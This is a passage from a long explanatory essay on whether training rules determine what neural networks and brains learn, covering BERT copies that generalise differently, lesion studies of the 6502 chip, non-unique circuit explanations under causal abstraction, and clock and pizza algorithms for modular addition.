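with the row growing to the left. The first three rows suggest a solid block, and the fourth already breaks the pattern.

*Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility* (2011) calls an automaton computationally irreducible if the only way to know its state after *n* steps is to run it for *n* steps. The main reason to think Rule 110 has no general shortcut is that it can carry out any computation, given a suitable starting row on a repeating background. A method for skipping ahead from every starting row would therefore also work for every computer program.

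Despite this result, some starting rows are perfectly predictable, such as a row of cells that are all off, which stays off for ever. Preparing the starting row and reading off the answer also take work, and *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025), which uses Rule 110 as an example, argues that a claim of universality makes sense only if it accounts for this work. The paper also constructs an automaton that can perform any computation but cannot sustain objects that copy themselves in any non-trivial way. So a biologist who knows that a rule can compute anything still cannot infer what will grow from it, or whether there is a shortcut to predicting what a particular genome in a particular egg will produce.

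Less detailed questions may also have a shortcut. In *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, Israeli and Goldenfeld grouped neighbouring cells into larger ones and looked at the row only at intervals. Some automata that are irreducible in full detail became predictable at this coarser scale. *Prediction* (2010) names Rule 110 as one of them, and compares the approach to describing the air in an office without following its roughly 10²⁵ molecules.

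Lillicrap and Kording doubt that the comparison with a gas will help with brains. Gas molecules are interchangeable and quickly lose any trace of their past, whereas each neuron may be unique and carry effects from early in life. This worry is reasonable for a brain that has learned a great deal, but the linear network is an exception. The network with 32 items and 1,000 properties had 32 units in its middle layer, and so 33,024 weights, each with its own history. Yet at most 32 pattern strengths describe what it has learned so far. Biologists have to find out case by case whether a growing brain has quantities like these, and the clock and wavefront suggest that parts of an embryo do.

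A version of Hiesinger's problem also arises in training, because an engineer normally gets a large network's weights by running the training program. Hiesinger told Brain Inspired that growing networks from a genome and selecting the best would take far more time and energy than training one for the same task. He accepts the extra time and energy because he thinks growth supplies information that a randomly connected network lacks.

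### One hundred copies of BERT

If the recipe determined everything important, networks trained with the same recipe should behave alike. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, tested this with BERT, a language model widely used at the time. They made 100 copies of a version already trained on a large amount of text, and trained each copy further to decide whether one sentence implies a second, contradicts it or does neither. The copies differed only in the order of the training examples and in the starting weights of the small final part that chooses the answer.

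All 100 copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on 9,815 new examples of the same kind as the training data. On average, two copies agreed on 93.1% of the answers. All the copies got the same 6,526 examples right and the same 526 wrong.

McCoy and colleagues then used a test designed to detect models that rely on shared words. "The doctor was paid by the actor" does not imply "The doctor paid the actor", although every word of the second sentence is in the first. A model that predicts implication whenever the words match will get every such example wrong, while random guessing would get 50% right.

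| What makes the shared words misleading | Lowest score | Average | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object swapped | 0% | 19% | 66% |
| A phrase such as "behind the manager" | 4% | 41% | 76% |
| A relative clause | 9% | 33% | 67% |
| Two nouns joined by "and" | 12% | 45% | 72% |
| A passive verb | 0% | 1% | 4% |

These scores are old and don't indicate how current models would do on the same sentences. But they show that models trained with the same recipe can differ considerably, even when one test makes them look nearly identical, as the first test did with these 100 copies.

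The copies also shared some weaknesses. Every one failed on passives, and the average was below 50% in every row. The recipe and data evidently pushed all of them towards matching words, and how far each one went beyond that depended on chance. Little was left to chance, because all the copies started with the same weights in the main body of the model. McCoy and colleagues guessed that repeating the earlier training as well would have produced even more variation.

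### How much of the variation is real

Two training runs can get different scores on a short test just because of which questions it contains. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) measured this effect by training two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each to judge whether sentences are paraphrases. The table gives the standard deviation of the error rate between runs, first measured on the test set and then estimated for all sentences of that kind.

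| Model | On the test set | On all such sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller BERT | 0.80 points | 0.21 points |
| Larger BERT | 2.24 points | 2.08 points |

Squaring the ratios shows that only about 7% of the variance in the smaller model's scores reflects real differences between runs, compared with about 86% for the larger model. McCoy and colleagues used the smaller model, so the narrow spread in their copies' scores on familiar examples may also be mostly luck. But that kind of luck changes scores by only about a percentage point, so it could not produce a range from 0% to 66%.

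Other evidence suggests that the copies had learned different strategies. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes some as using sentence structure with fair success and others as treating a sentence almost as an unordered bag of words. It cites a study of the same 100 models, which found that the two groups occupy different basins, or regions of low-error weight settings separated by settings with higher error. In the linear network, by contrast, training cannot settle into an inferior solution, because every stable end point computes the same function. Saxe and colleagues credit this result to earlier work.

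The basins help explain why the learning rule could not distinguish between the strategies. Both groups had low error on the training examples, and the rule depends only on that error. A strategy that fails on sentences that hardly ever appear in training adds almost nothing to the error.

### What else has to be specified

Repeating the run with the same starting weights and the same order of examples would produce the same network, apart from rounding differences on some computers. In that sense the rule fully determines the result. But as with Rule 110, knowing this gives no general reason why copy 17, say, should handle a swapped subject better than copy 18.

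How much chance affects what a network learns depends on the recipe. In an earlier experiment that McCoy and colleagues describe, researchers trained 100 copies of each of six types of network on examples that fitted two different grammatical rules. Some types adopted the same rule in nearly every run, while copies of other types were split between the two. The architecture can therefore determine which rule a network learns when the examples fit both.

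The form of the error signal also matters. *Error-based or target-based* studied model networks whose units communicate in spikes, and varied how many independent constraints the feedback placed on them. With the maximum number, every training run ended with the same internal activity, but with fewer, the runs ended in a range of different solutions.

McCoy and colleagues suggested giving models stronger built-in biases, or training them on sentences where the competing strategies give different answers. They noted that people who grow up hearing quite different sentences still learn much the same grammar, so something in human learning must narrow the options more than BERT's training did.

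Nobody knows the brain's training rule, so applying this approach to brains means working backwards to infer it. *Desiderata for normative models of synaptic plasticity* warns that it can be extremely difficult to capture everything a circuit does in a single objective, and that an objective that is too simple will miss some of the circuit's functions. Even a model that matches the brain well may not identify the training rule. According to *Beyond the reducing valve*, a large comparison found that networks with qualitatively different architectures and objectives predicted the brain's visual responses almost equally well.

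## A microprocessor and a tiny network: can rules be read off the parts?

Rules inferred from studying a brain are hard to check because nobody knows the correct ones. Two groups of researchers therefore tried inferring rules from systems they could inspect completely. One used a microprocessor whose logic engineers already understood, and the other used networks so small that a computer could go through every explanation of a certain kind.

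In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) studied an old computer chip the way neuroscientists study a laboratory animal. They took the idea from a 2002 essay in which the biologist Yuri Lazebnik asked whether a biologist could fix a radio. He imagined biologists shooting metal particles at many identical radios and noting which damaged parts went with which faults.

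The chip was the MOS 6502, the processor of the Apple I and the Commodore 64, and a nearly identical version ran an Atari game console. A team called Visual6502 had removed the casing with hot acid, photographed the chip under a microscope and traced the connections of its 3,510 transistors, which are electrically controlled switches. The resulting wiring diagram was good enough to simulate the chip starting up commercial video games and record the state of every switch at every moment.

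Engineers also know what a good explanation of the chip looks like. The chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and then changes one of its registers (small stores that hold one byte each) or sends something out. If the instruction is to add two registers, the decoder switches on an arithmetic unit. This unit contains one-bit adders made of logic gates, which turn inputs of 0 or 1 into an output of 0 or 1. An AND gate, for example, outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1. Each gate consists of a few transistors. The cycle of fetching, decoding and carrying out instructions describes the chip at the level of rules, and the transistors are the mechanism that carries out those rules.

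### The Donkey Kong transistor

Jonas and Kording used three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's behaviours. They disabled one transistor at a time by forcing its input high, which left the transistor permanently on. They counted a game as failed if the chip never drew the first picture.

| Games that failed | Transistors | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,565 | 45% |
| One | 186 | 5% |
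| Two | 200 | 6% |
| All three | 1,560 | 44% |

(The counts add up to 3,511, one more than the number of transistors that the paper gives for the chip.)

The chip's transistors form adders and other simple devices that any program can use, so none of them is for a particular game. A transistor might still be necessary for only one game because, for example, no other game uses a certain instruction before it draws its first picture. With three other games, the same transistor might turn out to be necessary for all of them or for none. A neuroscientist who found 186 neurons that were each necessary for only one behaviour might well conclude that these neurons specialise in it. Jonas and Kording jokingly suggest that there may be a Donkey Kong transistor, and then call the finding "grossly misleading".

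The rules of the games are in the program, which is stored outside the chip, so even a perfect study of the transistors could not have revealed what happens when a barrel hits the player.

The other rows of the table are no easier to interpret. A transistor whose failure stops all three games could belong to an adder or just pass on the clock signal that keeps the chip in step. One whose failure stops none could still matter later in a game, since the test ended with the first picture. The experiment also covered only transistors that were stuck on, and those stuck off might do different damage. Hassan and Hiesinger warned that disabling a gene may not reveal the rule it carries out, and the same problem arises here even though we can look up the chip's rules.

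Other standard methods did little better. Some transistors switched at a rate that depended strongly on the brightness of the latest dot on the screen, as some visual neurons do, but none of the paper's five examples directly helped set that brightness. The average activity of small patches of the chip had rhythms much like those in brain recordings, but these were a by-product of the computation. A statistical method for tracing influence between regions correctly found that the registers affect the accumulator, which holds the results of arithmetic, but in Pitfall it missed the accumulator's effect on the registers.

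The most successful method reduced the activity of all the transistors to six patterns. One of them closely followed the chip's clock, and another followed the signal that switches it between reading and writing memory. Both signals are important, but Jonas and Kording could recognise them only because they had a list of 25 known signals for comparison, which nobody has for a brain.

### Better experiments and evolved brains

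Jonas and Kording acknowledge that a video game is a poor way to study a chip. If the chip did the same sum repeatedly, and removing a transistor gave a wrong answer, that transistor would probably belong to the adder or to something that feeds it. They used games because neuroscientists face the same difficulty, since hardly any behaviour uses just one of the brain's operations. They also suggest comparing several processors and starting from a better theory, since someone who knew that processors contain adders could have searched for one.

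That last suggestion fits biologists' experience better than the idea of reading rules off the parts. Langen and colleagues could use the equator of the fly's eye as a test because they already had several stop rules to compare.

A more basic objection is that a small team designed the chip over a few years, while brains evolved. The chip has one type of transistor and does exactly the same thing each time. A brain has hundreds of types of neuron, far more connections per cell, random variation, and regions that can sometimes take over from damaged ones. Jonas and Kording accept that we should be sceptical about generalising from one to the other, but point out that most of these differences make the chip easier to study, so they do little to explain why a method fails on it.

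Lesions are less informative in the chip than in some brains, because the chip is a general-purpose machine and we would not expect its parts to specialise in a game its designers had never heard of. Parts of a brain can be much more specialised, such as the fly's DA1 smell neurons, which detect a male pheromone. Jonas and Kording reply that specialisation in the brain may be partly an illusion, since neurons in the same area often respond very differently. Each view may hold for different brain areas. The chip is therefore good evidence that a method can produce brain-like results without explaining anything, but not evidence of how often this happens in brains.

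### Every circuit in a tiny network

The chip's logic was designed before the chip was built, so Jonas and Kording knew what their analysis had failed to find. Nobody writes the logic of a trained network, and it may not have a single correct description. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested this possibility on networks that had learned logic functions. Their main example is exclusive or (XOR), the two-switch problem that a linear network cannot learn, in which the output is 1 only if exactly one input is 1.

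The network had two inputs, two hidden layers of three units each, and one output, with only 18 connections, so a computer could try every possible circuit. For each one, the team removed all the other units and connections and checked whether what was left still computed XOR. 85 circuits did so without error.

The team then tried to interpret each circuit by assigning a logic gate to every unit in it. A gate had to fit the unit's activations and the gates already assigned to the units before it. Each circuit had on average 535.8 such interpretations, or about 45,500 for the whole network.

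One circuit that Méloux and colleagues analyze, in a second XOR network of the same size, shows how this can happen. One unit in the first hidden layer is most active when both inputs are 0, less active when one of them is 1, and least active when both are 1. Turning these three levels into the 0 and 1 of a logic gate requires choosing a cut-off. With a cut-off at 0.321, the unit outputs 1 only if both inputs are 0, while with a cut-off at −0.003, it outputs 1 unless both inputs are 1. Both gates fit the data, and each leads to different interpretations of the whole circuit.

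The network uses neither cut-off, because the next layer receives the actual level of activity. Some of the conflict between interpretations therefore comes from describing everything with two-valued gates. Some of the listed interpretations also hardly differ. Two of them assign the same gate to every unit except the last, and their gates for that unit give different outputs only for a combination of inputs that never occurs when the network runs normally. A count of half a million interpretations could therefore include fewer distinct ideas about how the network works.

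### Intervening above and below

An explanation can also give the right outputs for the wrong reasons, so many researchers test explanations with interventions. The theory behind this test is called causal abstraction. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) proposes it as a foundation for mechanistic interpretability and uses it to describe many of the field's methods in the same terms.

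Suppose *L* is the network (the low level) and *H* is an algorithm that might explain it (the high level). A translation τ turns the network's activations into values of the algorithm's variables, and ω turns an intervention on the network into the corresponding intervention on the algorithm. The algorithm fits the network if

τ(*L*(*x*, *i*)) = *H*(*x*, ω(*i*))

for every input *x* and every intervention *i* in the test. Here *L*(*x*, *i*) is the state that the network reaches on input *x* under intervention *i*, and *H*(*x*, ω(*i*)) is the state that the algorithm reaches. On the left, we intervene in the network and then translate the result. On the right, we translate first and then intervene in the algorithm. Both routes have to end in the same place.

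*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that this kind of agreement does not by itself determine where in the network each variable of the algorithm lies. A stricter version, constructive causal abstraction, requires a separate block of units for each variable.

One algorithm that fits the second XOR network, for example, computes *P*, which is 1 if at least one input is 1, and *Q*, which is 1 unless both inputs are 1. It outputs 1 if *P* and *Q* are both 1. Méloux and colleagues found that the middle unit of the first hidden layer can represent *Q*.

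- Run the algorithm on the inputs 0, 1. This gives *Q* = 1.
- Run it on the inputs 1, 1, but replace *Q* with the value from the first run. Without the change, *P* = 1, *Q* = 0 and the output is 0. With it, *Q* = 1 and the output is 1.
- Run the network on 0, 1 and record the activation of the middle unit. Then run it on 1, 1 while holding that unit at the recorded value. If the output is again 1, the network has passed this part of the test.

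The output is wrong, since the XOR of two 1s is 0. This makes the test useful, because we would have no particular reason to expect an algorithm that matched only the network's normal outputs to predict the same mistake.

Suppose someone else claims that the middle unit carries a different variable, which is 1 if the second input is 1 and the first is 0. The rest of this rival algorithm checks whether the first input is 1 and the second is 0, and it outputs 1 if either case holds. This also computes XOR correctly. But the two algorithms lead to different predictions when we run the network on 1, 1 and replace the middle unit's value with one from another run.

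| Inputs of the run that supplies the value | Output if the unit means "not both" | Output if it means "second but not first" |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0 |

Méloux and colleagues measure the fit of each variable by a score called intervention interchange accuracy. With four possible inputs, there are 4 × 4 = 16 pairs of runs, and the score is

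accuracy = (pairs for which the network and the algorithm give the same output) / 16

If the network followed the first algorithm exactly, the rival algorithm would still be right for 10 of the 16 pairs, a score of 62.5%. In four of those pairs, both runs have the same inputs, so the intervention changes nothing. A middling score is therefore weak evidence, and the team counted only perfect scores.

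Even so, the explanation was not unique. In the main XOR network, they tried two algorithms, and both fitted perfectly, at a total of 159 places. In the second network, they tried all 56 suitable XOR formulas that could fit into its layers, and four passed, at 12 places in all.

These four formulas amount to two algorithms. One formula combines "at least one" with "not both", and another is "not (both or neither)". These are equivalent and occupy the same units, with 0 and 1 swapped. The other two formulas form a similar pair, so the 12 places reduce to six. The second pair is a different algorithm because it computes XOR in the second hidden layer and then checks again that at least one input is 1. In the first algorithm, either of two units can hold the value of "at least one".

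### From six units to language models

Méloux and colleagues found that larger networks were more ambiguous, even though a larger network has more detail for an explanation to get wrong. They varied the width of the hidden layers from two units to five and left out the networks for which they had found no explanation.

| | Median with two units per layer | Median with five units per layer |
|---|---|---|
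| Interpretations, starting from circuits | 38 | 910,000 |
| Places, starting from algorithms | 8 | 3,700 |

No network had exactly one interpretation of a circuit, and fewer than 2% had exactly one place where an algorithm could be located. The circuit figures are underestimates because the team ignored circuits that contained 70% or more of the network. Training a network to compute several functions at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to about four functions. More precise training had little effect.

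The team also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones. They could search only its last few layers, which had at most three units each, and found 3,209 circuits there that did the same job. Any working circuit in the earlier layers could continue through any of them.

These are still toy networks, but Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues looked for the same problem in language models in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026). They used five models from the Pythia family, with 70 million to 1.4 billion weights. The models had to continue a repeated sequence, so that after A B C D and later A B C, they should produce D. To find circuits, the team used a standard automatic method with sets of words or word pieces that were rare, common or in between in the training text. They ran it three times on each set, which gave 75 circuits in all.

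The circuits contained different connections, even when the team ran the method twice on the same kind of words. But a circuit found with rare words generally worked on common ones too. In every model except the smallest, the connections that most circuits shared were enough to recover at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Bayat Makou and colleagues concluded that the method had picked different samples from a large group of circuits that all do the same computation. Their tests also correctly detected separate mechanisms in small models that they had built to use different parts for two different rules.

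Different circuits are therefore not always evidence of different rules. The crabs are a slightly different case, because their stomach circuits produce the same rhythm with different conductances, and each crab has its own mechanism. The 15 circuits found in each model are incomplete descriptions of a single mechanism.

Other results are less reassuring. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) reports that its circuits were not interchangeable. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of certain groups of neurons in models from three families, and found that alternative explanations were common when the model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high. A circuit's measured accuracy also depends on how it is tested. Many researchers keep all the outgoing connections of the components they select. According to Bayat Makou and colleagues,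 this can make a circuit look up to 85 percentage points more accurate than keeping only the connections that belong to it.

### When the translation does the work

Another weakness of causal abstraction is that the equation doesn't limit how complicated the translation may be. Researchers usually allow only linear translations, typically a rotation of the axes along which they measure the activations. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that without this restriction, and under five assumptions, any algorithm for a task fits any network perfectly for interventions that swap in values from other inputs.

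- One could list the possible inputs one after another, as one can with all possible texts, even if the list never ends.
- Different inputs always produce different activations in every layer.
- In every layer, each possible output has some pattern of activations that leads to it.
- The network has enough room to hold the steps of the algorithm in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

None of these is very demanding for a language model. Sutter and colleagues show that, ignoring rounding, the second almost certainly holds for a transformer (the design behind most language models) with random starting weights. The third can fail in theory but seems to hold in practice.

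The second and third assumptions matter most. If no two inputs produce the same activations, the activations identify the input exactly. A complicated enough translation can then carry out the algorithm in place of the network by acting as a lookup table. It can identify the inputs behind the swapped values, look up what the algorithm would output for them, and set the activations to ones that produce this output.

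Such a translation can be proved to exist without anyone being able to find it, so the team tried to train some. In the first task, a small network had to compare four items and report whether the statements "the first two are equal" and "the last two are equal" were both true or both false. With linear translations, two of the algorithms fitted the early layers well but the third layer much less well, which would normally suggest that the network uses the relevant variables early on. With more complicated translations, both algorithms fitted every layer nearly perfectly. A third algorithm stayed at about 50%, probably because even these translations were not powerful enough. On untrained networks, the most complicated translation scored more than 80%.

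The second task used Pythia models and sentences such as "Juana and Kristi found a mango. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". The algorithm has one inner variable, which records the order of the two names. Only the models with 160 million and 410 million weights had learned the task. Complicated translations could still align the algorithm with the models that had not learned the task, and they reached 100% with untrained models.

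A model with random weights has no rule for who received the mango, so the rule must have come from the translation. These models also violate the fifth assumption, so the problem extends beyond the cases the proof covers. Méloux and colleagues found a separate problem. Each variable in their second XOR network lay in a single unit and needed no complicated translation, but more than one algorithm still fitted.

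### Simple translations and other remedies

The obvious remedy is to allow only simple translations, such as linear ones. As the largest Pythia model in the study learned the mango task, the linear translations' scores rose roughly in step with its performance, while a complicated translation scored almost 100% from the start. The team could therefore learn something about the model from the linear scores. But Sutter and colleagues admit that they cannot formally justify preferring linear translations, and even these sometimes scored higher than the model did on the task.

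Whether linear translations are good enough depends on how networks store information, which is part of what researchers are trying to find out. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) says that no large pre-trained language model was then known to store one of these variables non-linearly, although small recurrent networks can. It also notes that neuroscientists commonly use linear translations between brains and models, and that some critics find these too permissive and others too restrictive.

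Critics who call the method too permissive have a good case. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) searched a Pythia model for the rule that male subjects take singular verbs and female subjects take plural ones, which no competent speaker of English follows. The model's activations differ along one direction between "the man" and "the woman", and changing them along another direction makes a plural verb more likely. A linear translation can combine these two directions into one variable. When the team swapped this variable from a sentence about a woman into one about a man, "are" became more likely, as the rule predicts. The translation was only slightly more flexible than a rotation, although plain rotations produced a weaker effect.

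The same thing can happen with a more plausible rule. In a Llama model with 8 billion weights, the team found a variable that seemed to record whether to carry a one in two-digit addition. When they removed the two dimensions of activity that contained it, accuracy fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, so the model hardly depended on them. The team adds that models can compensate for missing parts, so the model may still normally use this variable despite the small drop. Removing parts was misleading in the microprocessor study, but it gave a useful warning here because the researchers had a definite claim to test.

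Another remedy is to test the translation on new inputs. When Sutter and Minder's team trained a translation with one set of names and tested it with another, the fit was poor, as one would expect of a lookup table. But the new inputs have to differ enough from the training inputs, because the same kind of translation did well on new sentences with familiar names. This test would probably not have exposed the absurd verb rule either. The false variable also worked on sentences the team had kept out of training, because the model distinguishes men from women in those too.

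Since each test misses something, Méloux and colleagues favour using several together and recommend the framework by Vilas and colleagues. They doubt that preferring the smallest circuit would settle much, because an explanation is not obviously wrong just because it has one more unit. A better requirement is that the parts left out of an explanation make no difference. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) proposes two more criteria for circuits, consistency and specificity. Circuits of whole components were consistent but not specific, and circuits of single neurons were the reverse. The 1,560 transistors that all three games needed would also fail on specificity.

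Méloux and colleagues also consider whether an explanation has to be unique. Physicists use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which make the same predictions, without difficulty. An engineer who only wants to predict or change what a network does can use any explanation that works. But someone who claims that a network uses one algorithm rather than another needs evidence against the alternatives.

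The most direct evidence comes from intervening where the remaining explanations predict different results. In the XOR circuit, two interpretations differed only for a combination of values that never occurs when the network runs on its own. An experimenter could force the network into that state to see which interpretation was right, but the result would not help explain how the network normally computes XOR.

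## Modular addition: different weights and perhaps one algorithm

XOR has only four possible inputs, so there is little to get wrong when explaining an XOR network. Modular addition is a harder test. The task is to add two whole numbers and keep the remainder after dividing by a fixed number *p*, the modulus. With *p* = 12 this is the arithmetic of a clock face, where three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock. With *p* = 113, a network has to handle 113² = 12,769 pairs of numbers, still few enough for researchers to check every one. A very small network can learn the task. Mathematicians also know this arithmetic well, so researchers have a good idea of which algorithms to look for.

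### Numbers as angles

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of these pairs. For a long time it could answer only the pairs it had trained on. After about 10,000 passes through them, it began to answer the others too, a delayed jump that researchers call grokking. The team then worked out from the weights and activations how the network adds. The network's algorithm treats numbers as angles and uses several whole numbers *k*, called frequencies.

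1. Turn *a* and *b* into the angles 2π*ka*/*p* and 2π*kb*/*p*, and store the cosine and sine of each.
2. Find the cosine and sine of the combined angle from products of the stored values, using cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y* and sin(*x* + *y*) = sin *x* cos *y* + cos *x* sin *y*.
3. Give each possible answer *c* the score cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/*p*).
4. Add up the scores for all the frequencies and choose the answer with the highest total.

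The algorithm needs no separate step for the remainder, because a full turn brings an angle back to where it started. If *p* = 5, *k* = 1, *a* = 3 and *b* = 4, the sum is 7, so the right answer is 2. For *c* = 2, the angle in step 3 is one full turn and the score is 1. For *c* = 1 and *c* = 3, the angle is 72° away from a full turn and the score is about 0.31. For *c* = 0 and *c* = 4, it is 144° away and the score is about −0.81.

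Nanda and colleagues call this Fourier multiplication, while *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) calls it the trigonometric algorithm. In *Grokking modular arithmetic* (2023), Andrey Gromov studied an even simpler network, for which he could derive suitable weights by hand. These weights also produce waves that reinforce each other at the right answer.

One frequency is enough when *p* = 5, but with *p* = 113 some wrong answers score almost as high as the right one. At frequency 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998, because 14 × 8 = 112, which is almost a full turn of 113. Other frequencies give that answer a lower score. The table shows the scores at the five frequencies the network used, with each frequency weighted equally.

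| Answer wrong by | *k* = 14 | *k* = 35 | *k* = 41 | *k* = 42 | *k* = 52 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5.0 |
| 8 | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.4 |
| 16 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.34 | 0.94 | −0.65 | 2.6 |

(The paper gives −0.56 for the last frequency in the bottom row, but the formula gives −0.65.)

### Taking frequencies away

A sum of five such waves accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's scores. A good fit alone could be misleading, so Nanda and colleagues also intervened and measured the loss, the quantity that training reduces. The intact network had a loss of about 2.4 × 10⁻⁷, whereas giving every answer the same probability would produce a loss of 4.7.

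Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output raised the loss considerably, while removing any other frequency did no harm. Removing everything except the five lowered the loss by 70%. The team also replaced the activations of 433 of the 512 units in the network's middle layer with simple formulas, each using a single frequency. This raised the loss by only 3% and did not change the accuracy.

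Another test used the ten directions of activity that carry the cosine and sine of the sum at the five frequencies. Keeping only these directions halved the loss, while removing them raised it to 5.27, which is worse than guessing. So the parts that the explanation leaves out make little difference, which can't be said of many circuits in language models. But these tests mostly concern what the middle layer passes on to the output, so they provide less evidence about how the network combined the two angles.

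The team trained four more networks that differed only in their random starting weights and perhaps other random choices, such as the training pairs. All four used the same algorithm, but with different frequencies.

| Network | Frequencies | Loss without them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 9, 19, 31 | 6.5 |
| 2 | 40, 44, 53 | 11 |
| 3 | 31, 45, 49, 52 | 6.7 |
| 4 | 17, 32, 42, 51 | 6.8 |

This is a clear case of one rule with different mechanisms. Because 113 is prime, multiplying every number by *k* and keeping the remainder only reorders the numbers. A circle at frequency 14 is therefore a circle at frequency 1 with its numbers rearranged, and addition works equally well on both. Nothing in the task favours one frequency over another, so chance can determine which ones a network uses, much as it determines which Dscam1 variants a fly neuron makes.

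Knowing the mechanism also changed how researchers understood grokking. Nanda and colleagues tracked how well the network would perform using only the five frequencies, and this measure began to improve well before the jump. In their account, the network memorised the examples during the first 1,400 passes and built the trigonometric algorithm over the next 8,000. The jump came afterwards, as weight decay (a penalty on large weights) removed what the network had memorised. They still could not predict when the jump would come.

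### Clocks and pizzas

A transformer's attention determines how much of each input to pass on, normally based on the inputs themselves. Scaling one input by an amount that depends on the other gives a product, which step 2 of the trigonometric algorithm requires. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained one network with normal attention and another whose attention always passed on both inputs equally. Both learned addition with *p* = 59, although the second could not use attention to compute products.

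They called the trigonometric algorithm the clock, and proposed that the network with constant attention used another procedure, the pizza.

1. Place *a* and *b* on a circle at angles *x* and *y*, as the clock does.
2. Take the midpoint between them. It lies in the direction (*x* + *y*)/2, at a distance cos((*x* − *y*)/2) from the centre. (If the distance is negative, the midpoint is on the opposite side.)
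3. Double the midpoint's angle to get *x* + *y*.
4. Give each answer *c* the score |cos(π*k*(*a* − *b*)/*p*)| cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/*p*).

The midpoints of all pairs with the same answer lie on one line through the centre, and these lines divide the disc into the slices that give the algorithm its name. The network can double the angle without multiplying its inputs, because |cos *t*| − |sin *t*| is close to cos 2*t*. It can produce each absolute value with just two units that output zero whenever their input is negative.

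In the example with *p* = 5, the numbers 3 and 4 sit at 216° and 288°. Their midpoint is 252°, and doubling it gives 504°, or 144° after subtracting a full turn, which is the position of the number 2. The simplest version of the absolute-value shortcut gives about 146°, which is close enough to identify 2 because neighbouring numbers are 72° apart.

The pizza's score is the clock's score multiplied by a factor that depends on how far apart the two numbers are. Here are three pairs whose sum leaves a remainder of 2.

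| Pair | Clock's score for 2 | Pizza's score for 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3, 4 | 1 | 0.81 |
| 0, 2 | 1 | 0.31 |

The factor is the same for every candidate answer, so it does not change which one ranks first. As long as *p* is odd and the calculation is exact, both procedures answer every pair correctly, so nobody could tell them apart by their answers alone.

### Telling the two apart

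Zhong and colleagues used two measurements. The first compared how an answer's score would respond to a small change in the stored values of *a* with how it would respond to the same change for *b*. Averaging treats the two inputs alike, so the responses should match in a pizza, while in a clock they generally differ. The similarity was 99% in the network with constant attention and 33% in the one with normal attention.

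The second measure, distance irrelevance, is near 0 if the right answer's score depends mainly on *a* − *b* and near 1 if that difference hardly matters. It was 0.17 with constant attention and 0.85 with normal attention.

They also removed all but one of the circles from the network with constant attention. The pizza formula then explained about 99% of the variation in the network's scores, compared with 75% for the clock formula. The network's accuracy fell to 32.8%, and it failed completely at particular values of *a* − *b*, as the pizza formula predicts. With three circles, it got 91.4% right. The other network still answered everything correctly with three circles, and its errors with one circle did not depend on *a* − *b*.

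| | Clock | Pizza |
|---|---|---|
| Answers when *p* is odd | All correct | All correct |
| Removing an important frequency | Scores become less distinct | Scores become less distinct |
| Score of the right answer | Same for every pair | Lower when the numbers are far apart on the circle |
| Small changes to *a* and *b* | Different effects | Same effect |
| Opposite numbers when *p* is even | No problem | Midpoint at the centre, so the circle gives no answer |

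The last row comes from the geometry. On a 12-hour clock face, the midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although their sums differ. With an odd modulus no two numbers are exactly opposite, but some come close. The network with constant attention had three extra circles on which the two numbers in each of these pairs lie close together, although these circles contributed little to its final answers.

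The clock description was also incomplete. With only one circle left, the scores of the supposed clock network varied with *a* + *b*, which the formula does not predict. Zhong and colleagues suspected that the network's last step was imperfect.

Further experiments mixed constant and normal attention in different proportions. As the share of normal attention rose, the networks switched fairly sharply from pizza to clock, and wider networks needed a larger share to switch. The data and the training rule stayed the same, so the architecture strongly influenced which procedure a network learned. Some networks with intermediate proportions may use both procedures, on different circles.

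These results cover only networks that store numbers on circles. Of the networks that learned the task perfectly, 34% of the one-layer transformers and 6–12% of those with two to four layers met Zhong and colleagues' standard for a circular arrangement. Others arranged the numbers along a line or a three-dimensional curve, and Zhong and colleagues leave their algorithms for later study. By contrast, *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) calls circular structure a robust regularity across studies of this task, citing Zhong and colleagues among others. Zhong and colleagues' standard required the four main patterns in the stored values to be almost perfect waves, so some of the excluded networks may have been nearly circular. Still, we should be careful about saying that networks in general add with clocks or pizzas.

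### A dispute about shuffles

Modular addition is an example of what mathematicians call a group, a set of operations that one can combine and undo. The 120 ways of shuffling five objects form another. Doing one shuffle after another always has the same effect as a single shuffle, but unlike in addition, the order matters.

Bilal Chughtai, Lawrence Chan and Neel Nanda, in *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), proposed that networks learn a generalised version of the trigonometric algorithm for all such tasks. The network represents each operation by a matrix (a table of numbers), multiplies the matrices for the two inputs, and compares the product with the matrix for each possible answer. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations, so multiplying them adds their angles.

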